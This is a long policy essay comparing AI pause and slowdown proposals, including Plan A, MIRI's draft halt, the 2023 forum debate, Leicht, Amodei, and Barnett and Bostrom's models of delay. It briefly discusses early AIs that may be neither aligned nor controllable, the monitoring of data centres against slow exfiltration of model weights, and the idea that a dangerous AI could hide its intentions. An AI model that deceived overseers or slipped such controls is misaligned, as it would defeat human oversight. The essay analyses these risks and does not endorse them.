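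If this went well, the AIs would become trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research, and people could put tens of billions of researcher-years into it. The roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies would need two million years to do even ten billion. Alexander hopes the result might be a new kind of AI that people could mathematically prove to be aligned. People would also have to decide what values it should have and how far it should obey governments.

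Scher and colleagues agree that automated alignment research might work if developers were much more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They give two reasons:

- Early human-level AIs may not be able to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them is more dangerous.
- The early AIs may be neither aligned nor controllable, and it would be hard to be justifiably confident that they were.

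Plan A has a reasonable answer to the second point. The AIs would be no smarter than the best humans, and their developers would have years to test the security around them. Alexander accepts that the same security measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

The first point is more troubling. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan to hand the work over to AIs just capable enough to automate both AI research and safety research. But AIs might be much worse at the conceptual parts of safety research, where answers are hard to check, than at improving AI. Developers would then have to build AIs that are extremely good at making AI more powerful in order to get ones good enough to make AI safe.

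More researchers wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a billion copies of one model could all make the same mistake, and people might not notice if the work looked convincing. The author who replied on the Alignment Forum concedes that making AIs competent at philosophy may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

### What supervised progress would cost

If frontier research continues, regulators would have to decide which of it is safe. They would have the same trouble telling safety research from capabilities research as under a domestic slowdown, and publishing the work would again partly solve this.

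But publication also helps anyone running a secret project. One commenter on *AI 2040* worries that people could use the published methods to make freely downloadable models dangerous. Another points out that governments couldn't take the information back if they later decided that openness was a mistake. MIRI's draft would instead prevent dangerous methods from spreading, but inspectors would have to look for hidden research.

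Someone must also decide when to raise the ceiling. *Plan A by AI 2040* sensibly favors making the pace depend on evidence about how hard alignment is, but two rival governments might read that evidence differently. Under a halt, the ban stays in place while they disagree, but under Plan A, disagreement uses up time that the planners think is limited, which gives both governments a reason to approve an increase they aren't sure about. The biggest decision is whether to hand control to the AIs at all, and the review notes that the planners avoid saying this would be wise.

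A slowdown would require more inspection than a halt. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. Plan A requires both checks, as well as agreement on how capable each model is. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

Slow connections would not be enough to protect the models. Copying a terabyte, roughly the size of the largest open models, over 20 years takes only about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. A data centre with a million customers would have to send out far more than this, so monitors would need to check the content of the data as well as the amount.

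The inspections would also extend beyond AI. In Alexander's example, America's economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they began at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, and China would have reason to fear it. The two countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both could monitor.

Breaking the agreement would also be more tempting than breaking MIRI's halt. A government that expelled the inspectors in 2037 would already have AIs as able as the best human researchers and a great many chips to run them on. Under MIRI's halt, it would start with much weaker models.

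Supervision on this scale would put a lot of power in a few hands. The plan leaves AI companies in charge of their own models, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. In a debate over whether *AI 2040* is really a deal, a co-author tells a critic that the possibilities for surveillance would be even worse under the alternatives they considered. That is plausible for an unregulated race. It is a weaker argument against a full halt, which would also need intrusive inspections but wouldn't create billions of expert AIs for a government to seize.

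## Whether critics and advocates meant the same policy

People who argue about Plan A can look up its details, but most arguments about pausing aren't about a written plan. A critic and a supporter can therefore both talk about "a pause" while thinking of different policies. This happens often, but it explains less of the disagreement than supporters of a pause tend to suggest.

### The 2023 forum debate

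In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who worry about AI discuss it. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that they "couldn't agree on basics of what they meant" by a pause.

Critics and advocates agreed somewhat more on what a successful pause would require. Governments would ban new models above some size, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, and enforce the ban at home by tracking advanced chips. They would also refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join. These requirements go far beyond the voluntary halt in the 2023 letter.

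Apart from that halt, which nobody defended, Alexander found three kinds of pause with supporters:

- A "surgical" pause comes just before AI gets dangerous, when safety researchers have the best models to study, and lasts as long as the lead over less careful rivals. If the West were two years ahead of China, it could stop for almost two years. Unfortunately, nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is.
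- David Manheim, whose essay *What's In A Pause?* helped to frame the debate, wanted a regulatory pause. Governments would set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines drugs, and could lift the pause once the agency was working.
- Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered Manheim with a defence of a total stop. This makes sense for someone who expects advanced AIs to fool the regulators, or to be dangerous even while the regulators are testing them.

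The race objection affects these three proposals differently. A surgical pause is designed around it, because the pause's length depends on the rival's progress. Manheim's version would restrict chip exports only to countries that neither cooperated nor regulated AI themselves. A total stop needs nearly everyone to join, and Alexander thought that would take either a diplomatic miracle or coercion. So showing that a six-month voluntary halt would waste America's lead does not count against Manheim's regulator.

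The participants did little to settle whether they meant the same policy. "Most people posted their manifesto and went home," Alexander wrote. The main exception was the discussion under Nora Belrose's essay, much of which was spent working out what everyone was arguing about. Manheim said afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents opposed something supporters weren't proposing.

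But Manheim also concluded that most of the remaining differences were about predictions. Better definitions would not settle how hard alignment is. People who expect alignment to go well oppose a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

Some participants also changed their minds about the same policy, which would have been hard if everyone had meant different things by it. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, used the history of nuclear weapons to persuade Manheim that a full moratorium would be harder to get than Manheim had argued. Matthew Barnett, another participant, convinced him that governments were more likely than he had thought to adopt a naive pause of fixed length.

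### Belrose's two arguments

Belrose's essay is mostly about the pause that governments would probably adopt if campaigners succeeded, which she distinguished from the ideal one. She expected this pause to bind only some Western countries. She also expected that it would not restrict chip development, because graphics chips have so many other uses.

Several of her objections follow from those two assumptions. Work can move abroad because other countries are outside the pause. An overhang builds up because chips keep improving. She cited a rate at which performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times higher after a ten-year pause. Neither assumption holds under MIRI's draft, so both objections are much weaker against it.

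A supporter might therefore reply that Belrose was criticizing the wrong policy. She anticipated this and added a note saying that she also opposes an effective global pause, because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Her worry that a pause would leave safety researchers stuck with old models also applies whichever countries join.

### Alexander's dialogue and the people he quotes

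The opponent in Alexander's comic dialogue of March 2026 makes a much cruder mistake by repeatedly attacking a unilateral pause that the supporter doesn't want.

The supporter tries to help by suggesting better objections, and answers each one. The first is that China might not agree to a pause. The supporter admits that its agreement isn't obvious, but says that informal talks with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well and that China has more reason to stop because it is behind. The second is that China might cheat. The supporter replies that each side could monitor the other's data centres, less intrusively than under some past nuclear agreements. The third is that a pause would mean losing the benefits of AI. The supporter replies that the two countries could agree in advance on a red line that starts the pause and green lines for ending it, and that people could keep using existing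 chatbots throughout. The opponent ignores all of this and repeats that China would race ahead.

Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, the supporter says, and Alexander backs this up in Astral Codex Ten with three quotations:

- PauseAI, the campaign group, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China would have to sign.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his book with Nate Soares, says the goal is for enough major powers to express willingness to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing.
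- David Krueger, the main speaker at a recent round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky's proposal is the clearest. PauseAI's use of the word "primarily" leaves room for other requests. Krueger's plan begins with companies, and he says he focuses on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down. His first step avoids being one-sided only because it is "conditional", which presumably means that each company would stop only if the others did.

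Still, all three reject the policy the opponent attacks. Alexander says critics who think someone is demanding a unilateral pause should name that person.

By the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which they described as a "reasonable pause", according to Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026). The bill would not quite pause frontier AI, since companies could keep training models in the data centres they already had. But an American law can't stop construction in China, so it is easy to see why a critic who had heard about the bill would think of a pause as something America does alone.

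### Supporters who would have America stop first

Critics also had some reason to picture a one-sided pause, because the 2023 letter's signatories asked companies to stop voluntarily and any company could refuse.

A more recent example is the AI Futures Project, whose position has shifted on whether American regulation or an agreement with China should come first. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the agreement with China comes before any serious American regulation. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it might be good to start in the United States and then expand. In November, Larsen and Dean wanted their American cap on research compute first, followed by Plan A or MIRI's halt. By 1 December, Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development "as soon as possible", partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

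This pause would begin unilaterally, but Lifland's plan has American companies resume development if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing the race.

The race objection applies to the period before that decision. Lifland and colleagues think China would need about a year to catch up if America halted, so the talks would have to succeed or clearly fail well within a year. Someone would have to judge that they had failed, and a Chinese government that wanted to overtake America would have reason to prolong them. Replying that "nobody wants a unilateral pause" doesn't answer this objection, though the objection doesn't make the plan a bad one.

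Alexander was therefore close to right about the best-known campaigners in March, and less right about supporters in general by December.

### What Amodei thinks of pausing

Dario Amodei's statements are harder to classify. In a television interview on 13 September, the weekend his first essay on pacing appeared, he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026)). But he didn't want to shut everything off. The interviewer asked about a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would prohibit superintelligence and carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Amodei called a complete ban the wrong direction because people would never get the medical breakthroughs.

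The lost-benefits objection here is made against a permanent ban. It would also apply to a three-year pause, but the benefits would then come three years late instead of never.

On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

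Six days later he wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" if China took part. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he put the chances of such a pause very low, especially of keeping it in place for long, but added that "we should try".

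Anthropic had already stated this condition in June, when it said that a real pause would need major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules everyone could verify (CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)).

Even so, the November and December statements are hard to reconcile. Including China in a pause answers only the first of Amodei's three reasons against one. A verified global pause would delay the benefits of AI as much as an American one, and if developers can build AI safely without a pause, they can do so whether or not China has stopped. If the other two reasons made a pause undesirable in November, it is hard to see why the world should adopt one in December. The most charitable reading is that in November he was thinking of the pauses he considers likely, and in December of a much better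 one he doesn't expect.

He does expect a slowdown from several sources. In his view, democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies, and chip controls, better security and action against distillation would hold China back enough to make that feasible. China would also restrain its companies somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party's control much as the country's technology industry once did. The two sides would reach a few limited agreements, such as hotlines for incidents.

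Reporters could fairly describe the Anthropic CEO's December post as support for a pause or as opposition to one. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), published by Fox Business, described it as support, while International Business Times reported him as saying that America should pause only if China does too. Someone who read only one of these headlines would probably put him on a different side from someone who read only the other.

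Lifland read the November essay closely, and his disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long alignment will take, not about wording. Amodei appears to think that good choices and a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require a deal.

### Judging the pause a campaign would produce

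Anton Leicht's dilution objection is different because he knows that campaigners want a treaty but doesn't think they will get one. In *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose the idea of a pause.

He thinks AI development is going fairly well. There are few idle chips that a better model could use, several companies compete, and democracies control the supply chain. After a pause, development could resume in worse conditions. He also expects any pause that passes to be the version that satisfies people who dislike AI for ordinary reasons. It would bind only America, and it would probably leave out export controls and limits on what companies do with unreleased models. He would rather begin with transparency, then add outside audits, and then find specific remedies for whatever dangers remain.

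Events in 2026 partly support his view, since politicians evidently can pass the easier part of a pause without the harder part. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for the largest data centres, and the governor of Texas ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state had finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In a July poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data centre in their community.

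The rest of the objection has less support. Voters who don't want a data centre nearby would probably have opposed one without a campaign for a global treaty. These measures probably didn't do serious harm either. A developer turned away by New York can build in another state, so the main effect on frontier AI may be some delay and expense.

One supporter of pausing published a section-by-section reply to Leicht's essay. The supporter argues that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, so it makes no sense to treat it as a random draw of a new future. They also expect America's security officials to resist a one-sided pause, and the president either to veto it or to negotiate an international one. If people worried about extinction had real influence, their second-best result would probably be controls on chips. Some of them would still welcome a data-centre moratorium just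 for the delay.

In response, Leicht conceded that he had not developed his comparison with a random draw very well. He said a pause might ruin the companies and investors behind today's approach, and others would then look for new routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones less dependent on a chip supply that democracies control. He found the prediction about security officials less convincing, because it required them to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but unable or unwilling to block it entirely.

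Leicht is more convincing in that exchange. I would have to be very confident in a long chain of political events to rely on it.

 

The dispute over whether campaigners could shape a pause is more evenly balanced. The supporter finds it odd to think that they would have enough power to make a pause popular but too little to shape it. Leicht thinks this is quite normal, because strengthening a movement somewhat is much easier than getting it to adopt precise and burdensome demands. A commenter pointed out, however, that the moratorium bill in Congress already had a clause on export controls, one of the provisions Leicht expected such a law to lack.

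Whether dilution makes a campaign harmful depends on what the campaign changes. Suppose it raises the chance of a strong treaty by p and the chance of a weak domestic pause by q. If the treaty would do S units of good and the weak pause W units of harm, the campaign is worthwhile when:

p × S > q × W

As an invented example, suppose a campaign raises the chance of a treaty by two percentage points and the chance of a weak pause by 15. If the treaty has a benefit of 10 and the weak pause a harm of 2, the expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.3, so the campaign does more harm than good. If the weak pause has a harm of only 1, the expected loss falls to 0.15 and the campaign is worth running. For Leicht's objection to hold, the campaign must make a weak pause more likely, and that pause must be bad enough to outweigh a small chance of something much better. Showing that a weak pause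 is likely isn't enough. The objection doesn't apply for supporters who think a weak pause would do some good.

### Leicht's later view of pacing

By November 2026, Leicht expected American politicians to slow AI down whether or not anyone campaigned for it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the speed of progress will frighten them and that the objection "but China" will no longer be enough to stop them. In Leicht's view, if nobody has prepared a clever method, they will use a blunt one, such as closing a laboratory or two or banning new models.

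This makes the dilution objection a reason to design a slowdown in detail. Leicht wants people to prepare limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards companies must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. He would combine them in sequence.

He also complains that no one knows what pacing means, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't materialise. He has a point. The employees who signed the July open letter wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which someone could endorse while opposing any slowdown today. Lifland and colleagues took the letter's title, "Pacing the Frontier", to mean controlling when AIs above a certain capability appear, which sounds much more like a policy already in operation.

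Yet in one case both sides have essentially the same policy in mind. Leicht gives making companies use all their compute for outside customers as an example of a blunt method, while Lifland and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing as a reasonable stopgap.

### When "that would be a failed pause" is a fair reply

A supporter can answer many of these objections by saying that a pause with such bad results would have failed, and that nobody is proposing a failed pause.

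This is fair when the critic blames a design for something it rules out, as the opponent in Alexander's dialogue does. It is also fair when failure would leave the world roughly where it started. If America and China negotiate for a year without stopping anything, then give up, they lose some diplomats' time. The same failure would be far worse under Lifland's plan, because American companies would have paused during the talks.

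The reply is unfair when the policy is likely to cause the bad result. Belrose expected the end of a pause to become a political fight, with a hasty restart and a jump in capabilities. A supporter of the 2023 letter could call that a failed pause, but the signatories set no schedule for lifting the halt, so a sudden restart would have been consistent with everything they asked for. If supporters count only pauses that go well, no result could be evidence against pausing.

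Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients stop taking their pills. They usually keep those patients in the results, because doctors need to know what happens after they prescribe a drug, including to people who don't follow the instructions. Campaigners are in much the same position as doctors, because they can recommend a treaty, but legislators and diplomats decide how much of it to adopt.

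It helps to ask supporters in advance what would count as failure and what in their design prevents it. MIRI's draft, for instance, has inspectors to catch secret training runs. A critic then has to explain why the inspectors wouldn't work, and can point out that America and China may each block an inspection at home. A supporter whose only safeguard is that governments should carry out the pause properly hasn't answered the objection.

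It would be unfair to compare the pause that politicians are likely to pass with the best imaginable version of the critics' alternatives. Leicht's audits could also be diluted, and the published reply asks what he would do if an auditor found a model too dangerous to continue developing. Amodei's slowdown needs strong regulation, effective chip controls and some restraint from China.

### Who meant which policy

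For supporters of a pause, the last column gives their objection to someone else's policy.

| Author | Policy meant | Objection made |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim, 2023 | A pause until a regulator is ready | Opponents were attacking something else |
| Belrose, 2023, main essay | A Western pause that leaves chip development free | Relocation, overhang, worse safety research |
| Belrose, added note | An enforced global pause | Unlikely to happen, and could lead to tyranny |
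| The opponent in Astral Codex Ten, March 2026 | An American pause, which the supporter disowns | China would race ahead |
| Leicht, *Press Play To Continue* | The domestic moratorium a campaign would produce | Dilution |
| Leicht, November 2026 | Blunt emergency measures | Poor design, for lack of preparation |
| 龙 on Amodei, September 2026 | A complete ban on superintelligence | Lost benefits |
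| Amodei, November 2026 | Stopping or pausing in general | Race, lost benefits, and no need for it |
| International Business Times on Amodei, December 2026 | A pause by Anthropic or America alone; he would back a verified global one | Race; a global pause probably wouldn't last |
| Lifland, December 2026 | An American pause followed by negotiation | A domestic slowdown alone would be too short |

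## Objections that remain under every design

People can agree on every detail of a pause and still disagree about whether to adopt it. Good enforcement weakens the race, relocation and substitution objections, because they depend on someone evading the rules. It doesn't weaken the objections about power, permanence and lost benefits. A pause that nobody can escape needs a stronger enforcer, leaves no outside competitor to force it to end, and delays the benefits of more advanced AI for everyone.

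### Power over everyone's AI

Nora Belrose worries that the global government needed to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe itself. How likely such a tyranny is depends on what the enforcer has to do.

Carlsmith is not especially worried about domestic regulators, since they wouldn't control any advanced AI themselves. He would worry much more if governments merged frontier AI development into a single project, or if one country used military supremacy to stop everyone else.

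International pauses tend to push governments toward concentrating control of frontier AI. A developer that wants permission to continue has to show inspectors its methods. Within one country, a neutral agency can keep those methods from competitors. Between the United States and China, each side would assume that the other's inspectors were passing on everything they saw. The two governments could avoid this problem by pooling their methods, which would end the competition, or by letting one government decide for both. They could also refuse everyone permission to continue, but then the pause would have no way to end.

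Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, accept that a government could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the current path is much more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that followed instructions, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They suggest limiting the enforcers' power through narrow legal authority, transparency and control shared between countries.

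This reply is strongest against critics who expect alignment to succeed, because a superintelligence can make someone a dictator only if it obeys them. It is therefore a fair reply to Belrose, who expects alignment to succeed. But it compares a pause with a nearly unregulated race, and she could prefer several competing companies under ordinary domestic regulation to either.

Supporters of a pause also point out that international inspections of nuclear sites and chemical plants have not led to a world government. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) similarly argues, against Belrose and others who expect a long halt to end in disaster, that growth and innovation continued in other industries when earlier restrictions held back one technology.

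Carlsmith expects an AI agreement to need more intrusive inspections than these, because countries and companies have so much to gain by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention had no effective verification, which let the Soviet Union run a huge secret weapons programme for years.

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Most governments would benefit from getting rid of tax havens, but they can't do it because a country that undercuts the others on tax attracts their money. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more.

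Breaking the pause would also get cheaper over time. Barnett cites evidence that the price of computing halves every two to three years. If a ban made computing 11 times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. If better methods also halved the amount of computing needed every nine months, a rate he cites for computer vision, the increase would be canceled in about two years. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor ordinary computers, and perhaps ordinary people. Barnett quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that lets officers check what the wearer is doing.

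One commenter replied that governments would abandon the pause long before they accepted anything like this. Barnett answered that totalitarian government is a real risk, since about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. That is true, but it doesn't show that a pause would make free countries become totalitarian. The commenter seems right about most democracies, at least while the danger from AI remains disputed.

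The best test of the two sides is how small a dangerous AI project could become before the pause ended. As long as such a project needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres, and the comparison with nuclear inspections is reasonable. If a home computer were enough, enforcement would require something much closer to Barnett's police state. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, and they want to restrict research partly to avoid the need for it.

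But research restrictions need surveillance of their own. Carlsmith thinks that monitoring closely enough to be highly confident that no secret research was happening anywhere would be much scarier than monitoring chips. He also thinks that limits on compute alone could probably hold for at least a few years. A short pause can therefore be enforced with much less surveillance than one lasting decades.

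It also matters who controls the enforcers. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so neither could easily turn it against the other, but smaller countries wouldn't have that protection.

### Whether a temporary pause would end

Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no predictable end date, though they might not last forever. He sorted past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans.

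His examples of lifted moratoria were narrower than the word suggests:

- **Recombinant DNA, 1974.** Scientists stopped only certain experiments, and guidelines replaced the halt within two years.
- **Genetic screening, 2013.** The US drug regulator told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health tests that it hadn't approved. It began to allow some of them in 2015.
- **Gain-of-function research, 2014.** The US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted this pause in 2017 and reviewed projects individually instead, but President Trump ordered a new funding pause in 2025.

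The nuclear example in the second group is more complicated than Barnett's summary. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, and the United States resumed too. In 1963, after these tests, the three countries signed the treaty that has lasted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. France and China didn't sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

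The informal moratorium collapsed after three years and a burst of testing followed, much as the race and overhang objections would predict. The lasting ban left its members another way to develop their weapons. A strict AI treaty would try to close off such alternatives, so governments would have more reason to end the treaty.

Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy have lasted better. Many countries forbid both, although the United States has no federal law against cloning a person. Congress has blocked American trials of embryo editing since 2015 by repeatedly renewing a clause in its annual spending laws. A ban with an expiry date can still be renewed if few people press for it to end.

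Far more people would press for an end to an AI pause than to restrictions on cloning, because companies have invested enormous sums and customers want better models. Recombinant DNA, where an active field wanted to get back to work, therefore looks like a closer comparison. But nuclear power also had a large industry behind it. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011, decided that summer to phase out nuclear power, and closed its last reactors in 2023. Germany had planned a phase-out before, so the moratorium wasn't the only cause, but it is still a good example of a short halt becoming permanent.

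Barnett gives two reasons why AI might follow the same path. If the law requires proof that a new system is safe, developers may be unable to provide it for decades, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions. Unused chips and ideas would also accumulate during the pause, so restarting would look more dangerous the longer people waited. Limiting chips and research as well would largely remove the second reason, but the first applies to any pause that requires proof of safety.

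Bostrom expects countries to have overwhelming reasons to break a pause, but he also expects the pause to continue by default. These expectations are in tension, though each could hold for a different kind of pause. He thinks a pause by the leading company ends naturally when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than practical decisions by officials. A tightly enforced global ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere.

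A global ban also needs someone to decide when to restart development. Bostrom compares that decision to getting into cold water. Someone who wants to swim may keep putting it off because the shock comes before the enjoyment. Leaders might similarly set a date for launching superintelligence and postpone it each time it arrived. They might also tend to be healthy and not very old, and so have less to lose by waiting than many of the people they govern.

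In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council can change policy only by consensus, so either the United States or China could presumably keep the halt in place against the other's wishes. Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and misuse before lifting it. These concerns are sensible, but each new condition would give somebody a reason to delay lifting the halt. Either superpower could leave the agreement if it lost patience, so the halt would probably last only as long as both governments preferred it to a race. The public and other countries would have less influence over how long it lasted.

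Carlsmith would avoid absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety, and keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks of further delay. He also mentions sunset clauses, under which the enforcers' powers expire unless renewed. These make a permanent pause less likely, but they also make the overhang worse, because companies that know the end date can have their chips ready for it.

Another answer is to combine a temporary halt with permanent restrictions. A commenter on Barnett's essay wanted governments to allow each kind of AI once experts had shown it to be safe, and to forbid the rest forever. Barnett said he would accept permanent rules that prevented dangerous AI if anyone knew how to write them. The two disagreed about whether developers need much extra time first.

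### What people lose by waiting

The lost-benefits objection gets stronger as a pause gets longer and covers more developers. If one company slows down, its customers can use a competitor's model, but if the whole world stops for 20 years, people will die of diseases that AI might have helped cure.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He first considers a choice between launching it now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, people would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

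(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. At that level, the average depends on a 3% chance that people live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence would extend remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%.

The more useful version asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety work advances, so after t years it is p₀ × e^(−rt). The expected remaining years of life are then:

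E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years they would gain. E(t) is highest at:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, it is best to launch immediately. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

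| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 1% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a long delay is unnecessary, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay for little improvement in safety. The case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on how the pause affects safety research.

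The model doesn't rule out MIRI's long halt. In it, someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects it to fall by 1% a year should want to wait more than 35 years, even counting only people alive today. MIRI's researchers are pessimistic enough that a result like this would fit their views.

Some of the results are sensitive to how people value the future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, immediate launch is best again. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the same two changes have less effect. Discounting raises the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3, and adding the better life after launch lowers it to 6.7.

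### A break-even example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now. Waiting a year makes sense if it improves the chance of surviving both the year and the launch. If d is the chance of dying during the year and p₁ is the risk from AI at the end of it, the condition is roughly:

(1 − d) × (1 − p₁) > 0.8

| Whose survival counts | Chance of loss in a year of waiting | AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
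|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 17.9% |
| People alive now, at the current world death rate | 0.75% | 19.4% |
| Humanity as a whole, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 19.9% |

The first two rows differ because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. Carlsmith thinks this rate is too high, because only about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months at his assumed death rate and about 11 years at the current rate. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but eight months looks much too short.

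The third row uses Carlsmith's rough figure for the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys civilisation. If the goal is humanity's survival, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by only about a tenth of a percentage point to offset that risk. Carlsmith thinks that should be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. His case would be weaker if the world became more dangerous, for instance because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

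### Whose lives count

Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people when the whole future of humanity is at stake. Barnett recounts that in 2003 Bostrom included future people and argued that a utilitarian might accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. In 2026, counting only people alive now, Bostrom often finds a delay of months or a few years best.

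Barnett doesn't find the older argument very convincing. It treats existing people as replaceable, and it assumes that a civilisation delayed by a million years would be as good as one that arrived soon. Counting future people doesn't always require extreme caution. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs AI against other threats to humanity as a whole, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

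Several commenters on Bostrom's paper objected that existing people care about more than their own life expectancy, including their children's happiness and the world's survival. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait, and that voters and governments put little weight on distant generations. He also said he would defend the paper's narrow moral view only as one part of a more complicated answer.

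Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), is much harsher, calling the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom's paper doesn't quite argue for racing, since he says that it supports no particular policy and that a short pause just before deployment could be very valuable. But "launch now" is easy to quote without the assumptions behind it.

People would also keep the AI they already have during a pause. MIRI's draft would allow continued use of existing models, as well as new systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars. People would lose whatever more advanced AI could do beyond that. If existing AI helped researchers slow ageing, that loss would shrink, because more people would live through the delay. In Bostrom's example, delaying superintelligence for 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within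 five years. But he doubts that weaker AI will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials.

Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose if it goes wrong. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years much more easily than an 80-year-old.

### People who think the danger is small

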